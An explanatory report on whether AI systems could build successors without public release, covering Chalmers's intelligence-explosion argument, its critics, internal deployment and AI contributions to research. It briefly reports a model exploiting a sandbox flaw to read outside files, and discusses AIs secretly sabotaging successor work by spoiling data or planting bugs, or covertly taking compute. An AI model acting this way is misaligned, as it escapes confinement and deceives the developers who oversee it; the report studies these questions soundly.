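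*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports using the AlphaEvolve system to speed up a kernel, a small low-level program, that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. The kernel became 23% faster on average, and total training time fell by 1%. If the whole saving came from that kernel, it had taken up only about a twentieth of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved about 5%. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources. That rule had been running for over a year when Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced the system publicly, so the company benefited from it before outsiders could use AlphaEvolve or knew that it existed.

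This is feedback from AI to AI development, and it partly automates a few engineering jobs. People chose the problems, wrote the scoring functions and decided what to put into use, and the Gemini models did not change while AlphaEvolve was searching. Novikov and colleagues called the gains "moderate" and said that the feedback took months to reach the next version of AlphaEvolve. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the company regularly used the system to optimise the design of its next AI chips. This is a wider use, but improvements to chips take even longer to benefit the model than improvements to training.

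### The frozen model

A fixed model limits recursion in two ways. First, a scaffold can only organise the abilities that the model has, so the gains from reorganising them eventually run out. Second, the same model writes every rewrite, so although better tools and prompts may help the improver, it does not become cleverer in the way that Good's argument needs.

The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both can switch to better models when those companies release them, but that improvement comes from outside the loop. A developer that owns its model can also let its agents work on training the next one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents could rewrite their own training scripts, but leave this for future work because training a model takes so much computation. Weco's eight days are a poor guide to how quickly a series of new models could be produced,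 because although its research agents trained models as test tasks, the loop never had to train a new language model for the agents themselves to run on.

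## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

I. J. Good moved from a machine that designs better machines to an explosion in a single sentence. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, took that sentence apart and rebuilt it as an argument with three premises, so that a critic has to say which one is wrong:

1. There will be human-level AI, at least as intelligent as an average person.
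2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI above human level, more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. If there is AI above human level, there will soon be superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

If all three premises are true, there will be superintelligence. The philosopher Chalmers calls them the equivalence, extension and amplification premises. He allows centuries for human-level AI to arrive and decades for each later step, so the argument does not depend on sudden progress.

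Each premise also carries the proviso "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. The proviso doesn't cover everything that could prevent an explosion, because the conclusion would then be almost empty. Running out of ideas for better AI, for example, would make one of the premises false rather than count as a defeater.

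The argument depends mainly on two assumptions. The first, behind the extension premise, is that people will build human-level AI by a method they can keep improving. The second, behind the amplification premise, is that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis.

### Human-level AI

Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

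Some philosophers object that human thought goes beyond anything a computer can do, or that a perfect imitation of a brain might understand nothing. Chalmers replies that an artificial mind need not be a conventional computer, and that the argument depends only on how the system behaves. Behaviour is enough here because a design for a better AI system can work even if its designer didn't understand it.

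In 2010, the history of the field was a better reason for doubt. Chalmers admitted that every route to AI had proved surprisingly difficult. He thought human-level AI was more likely than not by 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it before about 2040.

The argument may not need human-level AI. Chalmers notes that the chain could start from a system far below human level overall, provided that it could build a significantly better one. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, likewise thinks Good's ultraintelligent machine is a much higher starting point than necessary. The equivalence premise does not require release, so a system known only to its developer would satisfy it.

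### A method that people can extend

Some ways of making intelligence are hard to improve. Biological reproduction makes human-level intelligence, but, as Chalmers remarks, doing it better does not produce more intelligent babies. Brain simulation has a similar problem, since a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Learning algorithms are easier to improve, because researchers can refine the algorithm or train for longer, and today's language models are made this way.

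It would be quite a coincidence if humans were already close to the maximum possible intelligence, or if people's ability to create intelligence stopped at exactly the human level, as a critic could argue. Yudkowsky adds that human brains look poorly designed for much of what people now do with them. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and neurons fire at most about 200 times a second.

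The growing need for computing power is a more serious problem. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance. If each step up takes several times as much computing power as the last, a method that is extendible in principle can soon require more than is available.

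This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because of the scales used to measure progress. A fixed gap in chess players' Elo ratings corresponds to a fixed chance of winning, so a linear rise means that each new program beats the previous one as convincingly as that one beat its own predecessor. That is not obviously a disappointing result. Computing power is also only one input. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, which was rated around 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second, with the later program Deep Rybka 3, which reached 3,202 at 2.4 billion. Better algorithms more than made up for a fivefold cut in computing power.

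Outside use is not part of the extension premise either. Extending the method requires access to it, which the developer that invented it has from the start.

### Proportionality

Chalmers argues for the amplification premise by mathematical induction. Call the first system above human level AI₁, and its makers AI₀. AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀ by some ratio δ. If design ability grows at least in proportion to intelligence, the most intelligent system AI₁ can build surpasses the most intelligent system AI₀ could build by at least δ. Since AI₀ could build AI₁, AI₁ can build an AI₂ that surpasses AI₁ by at least δ. The same reasoning gives AI₃, and so on.

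More formally, let G(x) be the ability of system x, and let G′(x) be the highest ability of any system that x could create. Proportionality requires that whenever a is more able than b,

G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

If δ is 1.1, each system is at least 10% more capable than its maker, and 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold gain. The thesis only has to hold for the number of generations needed to reach superintelligence.

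Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. Suppose the first system is 10% better than its human makers, the next is 5% better than the first, the one after that is 2.5% better, and so on. Even if the series continued forever, no system would be more than about 21% better than the original human makers.

Chalmers defends proportionality with the example of Alan Turing. He suggests that Turing was only a fairly small amount better at design than an average person, yet he could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad has several good objections. The example comes from the first years of computing, before the easy discoveries had been used up, so it is weak evidence about the fiftieth generation of AI systems. It is also unclear whether Turing's advantage as a designer was small, or whether his machines could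 design anything. And some of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him but unable to design a computer.

Chalmers's fallback is that a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still produce some of the effects of an explosion. But his paper offers little direct support for the thesis itself. In 2012 he answered 26 commentaries in a reply also titled *The Singularity*, and was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the thesis.

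The induction involves only a system and its maker, so customers play no role in it. Outside use could still matter indirectly, by providing resources. Chalmers observes that most feedback loops in nature stop when they run short of something such as energy, and mentions money as another possible limit. He expects energy and money to last for many generations, but does not ask where a developer's money would come from.

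### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, is willing to suppose that machines will approach human intelligence, but he doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeded people's by orders of magnitude. He thinks this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, because fast growth usually slows down. For example, a well-known 1960 model, based on growth at the time, predicted that world population would become infinite by 2026. Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

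One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find once people have found the easy ones. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator, but by the 2000s the same amount produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep computer chips improving at the same rate rose eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem itself, whoever is working on it.

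His next reason is bottlenecks. If a tenth of a process cannot speed up, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. There are also physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.

How much this objection weakens the argument depends on which version of the claim is at issue. Thorstad is criticising forecasts such as a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence approaches infinity after 18 months. Chalmers's argument requires much slower growth. Thorstad himself calculates that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would grow a thousandfold in twenty, well within the decades that Chalmers allows. *Rebooting the singularity*, a defence of the hypothesis against recent philosophical critics, states it in a still weaker form, as a period of rapid technological progress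 once AI systems can contribute to AI research.

Diminishing returns do not rule out acceleration either. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) analyses a standard economic model in which researchers duplicate one another's work and ideas become steadily harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, progress in that model is slower than exponential. If AI does the research, however, each gain in efficiency lets the same chips do more research. Growth becomes faster than exponential when this extra labour outweighs the rising difficulty. We therefore cannot tell whether diminishing returns will prevent acceleration without measuring how quickly ideas get harder to find.

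Ord adds a qualification that matters for Chalmers's argument. Models like this one track how much work AI can do with a given amount of computing, so they describe what he calls an "efficiency explosion", in which the AIs doing research become more numerous but no cleverer.

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Yudkowsky observes that a capable system, unlike a heap of uranium, would look for ways around an obstacle, but some steps may take time however capable the system is. Even so, a bottleneck limits an explosion without necessarily preventing one. If bottlenecks held the speedup to tenfold, a year of AI progress would still take only about five weeks.

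None of Thorstad's reasons depends on release. If they are right, they apply to a secret project as much as to a public one.

### Yudkowsky on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky agrees with Thorstad that the main issue is the rate of return, meaning how much additional thinking ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve its algorithms or add hardware. He illustrates this with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team set off in Chicago in 1942. The key number was k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. A reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

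Fermi's pile had a neutron multiplication factor (k) of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons arrived late. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same k, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the delay before each reinvestment can matter as much as the return. Yudkowsky says he does not mean this as an argument by analogy, and he describes three possible outcomes for AI.

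In an "intelligence fizzle", returns are logarithmic. If 1,000 units of work produce a gain of 3, reinvesting that gain gives 1,003 units of work and a gain of only 3.001. In an "intelligence combustion", returns are slightly above break-even, and AI gradually speeds up a world economy that keeps contributing to AI research. This is the only one of the three scenarios that depends on AI being used outside its developer. In an "intelligence explosion", one project's system makes large gains with computing power it already has or can quickly obtain. Yudkowsky imagines that a hedge fund, a university, Google or a government might run the project, and mentions no customers.

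Yudkowsky thinks an explosion is likely, and his main evidence is human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it might have if each improvement to the brain had been much harder than the last. Natural selection is also very slow. In a population of 100,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage needs about 768 generations to spread to everyone. And smarter brains did not improve natural selection, whereas a smarter AI system could do better AI research. Yudkowsky argues that if a constant, unintelligent process got steady returns, an improving, intelligent one should get explosive returns.

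The fossil record doesn't justify that much confidence. It shows brain sizes and tools but doesn't measure intelligence, and Yudkowsky concedes that natural selection may have come to favour intelligence much more strongly over time. In that case, steady progress could hide falling returns, although he thinks the scope for this is limited. He also concedes that the steps that are hard for engineers may differ from those that were hard for evolution. All the evidence concerns brains up to the human level, while the amplification premise is about what happens above it.

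The history of computer chips shows why the two writers disagree. Thorstad emphasises the eighteenfold rise in research effort. Yudkowsky emphasises that chips improved far more than the effort grew, even though their designers' brains did not improve. By Thorstad's own figures, the number of transistors in the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022. If the designers' thinking had sped up by even a small fraction of the improvement in their chips, they could easily have supplied eighteen times the effort, although their factories would not have sped up to match. So past returns to human research don't directly show what would happen if the research also improved the researchers.

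Yudkowsky expects any system that improves itself without outside help either to stall or to undergo an intelligence explosion, with only a narrow range in which progress would be steady. But at AI companies, people and models are improving the next models together, and that stage could last much longer than his view suggests.

### If intelligence is not one quantity

All three premises compare amounts of intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists explain this by a general factor called g. Some critics regard g as a statistical artefact. Even if g is real in people, the same abilities need not go together in machines, so a system that programs brilliantly might reason badly about politics. If intelligence is not a single quantity, then "more intelligent than the most intelligent person" may not mean anything definite.

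Chalmers replies that the argument doesn't need the concept of intelligence. It needs an ability, G, that helps to create systems with more of G. Programming is a plausible candidate. The argument also needs another ability, H, that rises when G rises far enough and that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. If these conditions hold and there are no defeaters, both G and H explode.

This saves the form of the argument but makes its conclusion less certain. Chalmers accepts that the link between G and H is an open question, and that programming ability might increase explosively while the ability to solve scientific or social problems improves far less. He hopes that a system lacking some ability could at least design another system that had it.

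How to measure intelligence remains a problem. Chalmers admits that if his argument works for one measure, it will almost certainly fail for another, such as the logarithm of the first. Defenders therefore have to choose a measure that tracks something people care about, rather than whichever one makes the growth curve steep.

In an internal loop, the relevant G is skill at AI research, which can grow even if it is useful to no one else. H matters much more to people outside the loop.

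### Whether a system would build its successor

Those able to build a successor might not want to, and Chalmers considers this lack of motivation the most likely obstacle to an explosion. People might decide to stop, but when he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the US government would probably not block such research, for fear that another country would get there first. AI systems might also be unwilling, because their makers designed them that way or because they realised successors were not in their interests. A defender can reply that a single superhuman system that wants to build greater ones is enough. Chalmers accepts this if that system comes first, but thinks that otherwise existing systems might hold it back.

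The usual view is that almost any system would want to improve, because being smarter helps with nearly any goal (see *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* on the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies). Salib (2024) disputes this in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. The paper takes an argument people normally make about themselves, that they have reason to fear a more capable system whose goals differ from theirs, and applies it to an AI system that is thinking of building a more capable successor.

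Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that a system may not be able to just copy its goal into a successor, because a trained system may not pursue the goal its makers rewarded. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest. It had apparently learned to value keys. Similarly, a system rewarded for making paper clips might come to care about bending metal. If it trained a better system with the same rewards, the successor might come to care about casting metal instead. The successor would make more paper clips, but the original would regard it as a dangerous failure.

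The original system cannot simply copy its learned values, because they are spread across billions of numbers that nobody can yet interpret. Changing itself gradually may not help either because, as Salib points out, once its goals had drifted, the altered system would have reason to keep the new ones.

The outcome then depends on the order in which AI systems acquire three abilities: seeing this danger, improving themselves, and giving a successor the goals they want it to have. Salib expects them in that order, from easiest to hardest. Most people can understand the danger, far fewer can advance AI research, and nobody has solved the problem of setting an AI's goals. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

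That condition is the weak point when the developer is in charge. Salib allows that people could push ahead themselves, or could use systems that work simply as tools and have no model of their own goals. In an internal loop, a company decides to train the successor and gives its AI systems parts of the work. An unwilling system would have to refuse, which the developer would notice, or secretly sabotage the project. Salib thinks AI systems might sabotage it by spoiling data or planting bugs. But a developer would tend to keep the systems that cooperated, including any that did not care what their successors valued.

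He also accepts that some improvements are less threatening to the system that makes them. Using faster hardware or running more copies leaves its goals mostly unchanged, although copies that each valued only their own achievements might become rivals. A company can do both without having the model design a new mind.

Salib reported in 2024 that GPT-4 could explain the danger but did not seem very good at machine-learning research. Anthropic's models now write most of the code the company adds to its codebase, so being able to explain the danger has not kept models out of the work. This doesn't refute Salib, whose argument concerns systems that act on their own goals, which today's models may not do. But it suggests that the developer's willingness matters more than the model's for now, and a developer can be just as willing to build a successor it never intends to release.

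### Which premises need evidence

Some of the steps are conceptual. An extendible method is extendible by definition. In Chalmers's terms, a system that has an ability, enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances will use that ability. If proportionality holds for enough generations, superintelligence follows by induction. Choosing a measure of intelligence is also partly conceptual. Reading the premises is enough to see that none of them mentions release, so if they are true, they could all be true of a chain of systems inside one company.

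Only evidence can show whether the methods people actually use will extend past the human level, and what that would require. It is also the only way to find out how fast returns diminish, whether skill at AI research brings other abilities with it, and whether AI systems and their owners will keep going while resources last.

A developer could test proportionality directly by giving each new system and its predecessor the same task of building a successor and comparing the results. Weco's ignition test, which its system has not passed, was a small version of this. Thorstad's objection to the Turing example would also apply to a more encouraging result, because good results over three generations would not show that the pattern continues for thirty.

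## What it means for an AI system to be deployed

Chalmers's argument has no premise about releasing an AI system. Whether a chain of successors could run without deployment is a separate question that depends on what "deployment" means. Customers usually consider a model deployed once they can use it. Inside AI companies, deployment can begin much earlier, when staff start working with the model. A chain of successors requires some use of the models inside the company, but it might not require releasing them to customers.

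### Degrees of use

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), defines internal deployment as making a system available "for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". Stix and colleagues expect companies to use a growing number of systems only internally, possibly for the systems' entire working lives.

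The definition of internal deployment covers availability as well as use, so it includes a model that staff could use but never do, although an idle model cannot help build anything. The word "exclusively" also implies that internal deployment ends when the first outsider gets access. In practice, staff keep using a model after its release, and that work can still contribute to a successor. The important facts about each system in a chain of successors are what work it does and who else can use it.

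A system can be in use to very different degrees:

| Degree of use | Who can use the system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing only | Nobody, for real work; staff and outside testers examine it | Early snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview |
| AI R&D only | Researchers, engineers and their AI agents | OpenAI's Astra under the restrictions of August 2026 |
| Whole company | Staff in any kind of job | Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026 |
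| Selected partners | A few outside organisations, often for limited purposes | Mythos Preview from April 7, 2026 |
| General release | Anyone who signs up | Claude Fable 5 from June 9, 2026 |

A single model can be at two of these levels at once. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone with extra safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners. Other cases fall between levels. Anthropic lets only vetted people and organisations use the later model Mythos 5.1 directly, but business customers can benefit from it through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities.

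General release may also exclude the use that matters most for building successors. Anthropic released Fable 5, a very capable model, to the public in June 2026 with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen what the main model is doing. Some of them detect attempts to build advanced language models, including work on pretraining pipelines and AI chip design. When these classifiers trigger, an older Opus model takes over, so the public doesn't get Fable 5's full help in building a rival model. Anthropic says it wants to avoid speeding up other developers who may not have comparable safeguards.

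### Why the chain needs internal use

Suppose system A does a substantial part of the work of building system B, and B does the same for C, the last in the chain. To contribute to B, A has to write code, run experiments or produce something else the developer uses. Doing this work inside the company makes A internally deployed, and the same is true of B. The company could train and test C and then never use it, because C has no successor to build. In a chain of n systems, at least n − 1 must therefore be in use for AI R&D.

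Work that a model does to help build its successor is AI R&D, even if the company calls it a test. For example, before each release, Anthropic gives the new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. This is a test if the company only records the score, but it becomes AI R&D if an engineer copies the faster code into the program that trains the next Claude.

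A system might also work on a successor without permission, in which case nobody would have decided to deploy it. Test environments do not always contain a model. While an outside partner was testing Mythos 5.1, the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the environment meant to confine it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. Reading some files falls far short of obtaining the compute to train a new model. A system that secretly took that compute from its developer would still be working inside the company, but without authorisation.

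If "without being deployed" means that nobody uses the systems at all, a chain of AI systems building their successors is impossible by definition, because building a successor is a use of the system. If it means "without being released", the answer depends on what AI systems can do and what a developer needs from outside.

A chain of AI systems in which each builds the next requires only a little deployment. The sales staff and most of the engineers don't need the model. A company could limit each system to one research group, or to a set of agents that a few people supervise, and that would be enough internal use for the chain to continue.

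### A model that only writes training data

The hardest case for this argument is a model that only produces training data. This case is realistic, since Anthropic trained Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 partly on text generated by other models.

A developer could finish a model and give no employee access to it. The model could have no tools and no way to run code. A program could still send it a million questions, filter the answers and add the best ones to the training data for the next version. Nobody would be using the model in the everyday sense, and people might never read most of what it wrote.

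A model that answers questions to produce training data for its next version is still internally deployed, because preparing datasets is part of AI R&D. This use also fits the definition from Stix and colleagues, which allows for access by other AI systems as well as by people. It is less clear whether the next version counts as a successor. If people wrote the questions and designed the filter for the answers, and most of the training data came from elsewhere, then the old model supplied some of the data but did not do a substantial part of the work. If it also chose the questions and judged the answers, its share would be much larger.

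Reinforcement learning is a more awkward example, because the model's weights keep changing during training, and each new version produces the next attempts at the training tasks. It still makes more sense to treat the whole run as the construction of one system. If each adjustment created a new system, an ordinary training run would be a chain of thousands of successors, each used only to train the next. That would refute the argument, but it would also make "successor" almost meaningless, because every such run would count as recursive self-improvement.

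Whether a model counts as deployed can still change after a run ends. Suppose the developer saves the model's best attempts and uses them a year later to train a different model. The old model has then contributed to another system, even though nobody intended it to do real work during the run. A company that wanted to know which of its models were in use would have to track their outputs as well as their users.

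### Mythos Preview before and after April 7

Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for 42 days before partners got access. In a passage reproduced in the forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the company wrote that it had come to use the model "quite broadly", often with more freedom to act and less frequent human involvement than it gave earlier models. In March, it polled 130 employees from its research teams about how much more they produced with the model. Mythos Preview was therefore already helping with research when only Anthropic's staff and some outside testers and pilot users had access.

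The partners that got access in April, through a programme called Project Glasswing, could use the model only for cybersecurity, so Anthropic was still the only organisation that could use it freely for AI research.

In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the model of that name the first since OpenAI's GPT-2, in 2019, that a developer initially withheld from the public altogether. This comparison can only include models that companies announce, so it would miss any that a developer kept secret.

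Anthropic released Fable 5, the first model of this class available to the public, on June 9, 105 days after its staff began using Mythos Preview. Research teams were using Mythos Preview for their ordinary projects while the company was developing its next models, so some of that work probably went into Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If Mythos Preview did enough of that work, it helped to build a successor without ever being on general release. That would be one step of the kind an internal loop needs, but it would not be a loop, because the successor went to the public almost as soon as it was ready, and Anthropic still judged Mythos 5 to be well below the level of its human engineers in AI R&D.

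### The withdrawal of June 2026

Three days after that release, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw both models from its customers. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company it would need a licence to export, re-export or transfer them within the country, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The restriction covered every location outside the United States and all foreign persons inside it. The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards.

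Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that the order also applied to "foreign national Anthropic employees". The company announced that it was removing access to the two models "for all users" and that its other models would stay available. Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

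According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths Fables and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, the order still allowed US citizens to use the models, in theory, so American employees could lawfully have continued. News reports differ on whether permanent residents were also exempt. Albergotti (2026) wrote in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the government had told Anthropic to limit access to citizens. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* reported that employees with green cards could continue. The second account fits the usual US export rules, which do not treat permanent residents as foreign persons.

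It is less clear whether those employees did continue. "All users" could include staff or mean only customers. Anthropic's reason for shutting everyone out applies poorly to its own staff, because it can find out which of its employees are foreign nationals much more easily than it can check hundreds of millions of customers. Most likely, internal use continued with fewer people, but Anthropic's two statements do not confirm this.

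The Council on Foreign Relations points out that some of the people who created and maintain these models are foreign nationals, so losing foreign staff could have been serious. A forum post, *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, mentions estimates that foreign nationals make up 30% to 70% of Anthropic's employees. It gives no source, and the range is too wide to show how much research the order disrupted.

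The ban lasted two weeks for foreign employees. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter removing the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and "Anthropic's foreign national employees" (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Other customers waited longer. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on July 1, nineteen days after the order.

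Anthropic's development work continued in the meantime. *The Once and Future Fable 5* records that the company released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. Most of the work on Sonnet 5 must have come before the order, so its release is weak evidence of what Anthropic did in those nineteen days. Mythos 5.1 is slightly better evidence. Anthropic released it on September 1 and gives its knowledge cutoff as June 2026, so the company was probably training it around the time of the withdrawal or soon afterwards. Neither release shows which models the staff were using.

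The order concerned who could use the models and, as reported, did not restrict what American employees could use them for. A government could therefore remove a system from the market without stopping its developer from using it to help build a successor. That month, the United States also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). A developer may in this way end up with an internal or partner-only system without having planned one, though the rules on internal use are a separate matter.

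### How long other systems stayed inside

Companies rarely publish when their staff start using a model, so most known figures for the gap between internal use and public release are estimates, and they do not all measure the same thing.

| System | Start of the gap | End of the gap | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, August 2022 | Release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training, date uncertain | Release, June or October 2024 | 2 to 9 months |
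| AlphaEvolve | Google starts using a scheduling rule the system found | Public announcement, 2025 | More than a year |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use, February 24, 2026 | Partner access, April 7, 2026 | 42 days |

The figures for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from a forum comment on *If the trend toward long periods of internal-only deployment continues*. The range for Sonnet is wide because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said only that it was trained 9 to 12 months earlier. Two versions had been released, about seven and three months before he said this, and he did not make clear which one he meant. The gap between training and release was 2 to 5 months if he meant the earlier version, and 6 to 9 months if he meant the later one.

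Both figures count from training. A developer must still do post-training and safety tests after pretraining ends, so OpenAI's staff may have had a useful version of GPT-4 for much less than seven months. They could also have started using an early snapshot before training was complete, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview. The AlphaEvolve entry measures something different, since it does not show how many people were using the system.

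The commenter thought internal periods had stayed flat or become shorter up to early 2025. Mythos Preview's 42-day internal period ended when selected partners got access, while those for GPT-4 and Sonnet ended with general release, so the comparison doesn't show whether the trend continued. The sample also leaves out any system that a company used internally and never announced. These systems would matter most in an internal loop, and their internal periods have no end date.

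The same commenter points out that if AI speeds up AI progress, the gap between what a company has and what the public has could grow even if the delay stays the same. At the present pace, a six-week delay puts a developer's staff six weeks of progress ahead of the public. If progress became five times as fast, the same delay would put them ahead by about thirty weeks of progress at today's pace.

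## What AI systems already contribute to building their successors

A longer period of internal use helps a developer build successors only if its models do useful research in that time. Since June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much research their models do. The companies chose what to publish, and both are trying to automate research, so it matters how they made each measurement. Some of the most striking results come from Claude Mythos Preview, at a time when the public could not use it.

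### Writing code

AI systems have taken over more of the coding than of any other part of AI development. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This figure may understate Claude's share, because the company's tracking misses some of the code Claude writes and counts other automatically generated code as not Claude's. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

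In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would have done by hand. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but the company would probably have left most of those errors alone without Claude, so Claude did not save it four years of labour. In an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, 27% of the work they did with Claude was on tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

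The quality of the code is harder to establish. Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but another Claude model judged the results. Code can also pass tests without being good enough to use. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's tests. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about equal, though some disagree.

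Mythos Preview accounts for only part of the rise in output. Code per person rose from 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. Staff had general access to Mythos Preview for only the last five weeks of that quarter, so earlier models, which customers could also use, probably produced much of the increase.

### Experiments with a fixed goal

Anthropic tests how much each new Claude model can speed up code that trains a small AI model. The Claude model works in a miniature research loop, rewriting the code, running it, timing it and trying again. The result has to pass the same correctness checks as the original. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

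A 52-fold speedup is possible only because the starting code leaves so much room for improvement, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a speedup of real training. Code that engineers have already tuned leaves much less room. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, shortened Gemini's total training time by 1%. Comparing the models is more informative because they were all given the same task. Within a year, Claude went from roughly matching a day of skilled human work on this task to far exceeding it. The model that far exceeded it was available only to Anthropic and a few partners.

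In a second experiment, Claude agents also had to come up with the ideas. Anthropic gave them the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% means that the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% means that it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in around a week. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another. They reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

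The agents had far more working time than the people, who would have had about 80 hours between them in a normal week, so the agents were not necessarily better researchers hour for hour. That matters little to a company that can easily spend $18,000. A more serious weakness is that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, since a method has to work at full scale before it can improve a successor. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and optimizing for the highest score can produce methods that work only under test conditions. Anthropic's article doesn't name the version of Claude, so it is unclear whether outsiders could use the same model at the time.

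### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested how well Claude models decide what to try next in research. It collected real coding sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. Several Claude models were given the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude, which was also given the rest of the session, judged whether the model's or the researcher's idea was better. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

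Anthropic chose these moments because the researchers had made mistakes, which favours the models. On 127 other moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

As a rough calculation, suppose that every decision in a session is of one kind or the other, that researchers take a detour at a fraction f of them, and that both percentages hold for Mythos Preview. The model then has the better idea in 0.64f + 0.20(1 − f) of cases, which is more than half only if f is above about 0.68. Letting the model direct the work all the time would therefore make sense only if researchers went wrong at more than two-thirds of their decisions. The test better supports asking the model for a second opinion when work has stalled.

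### Working with less supervision

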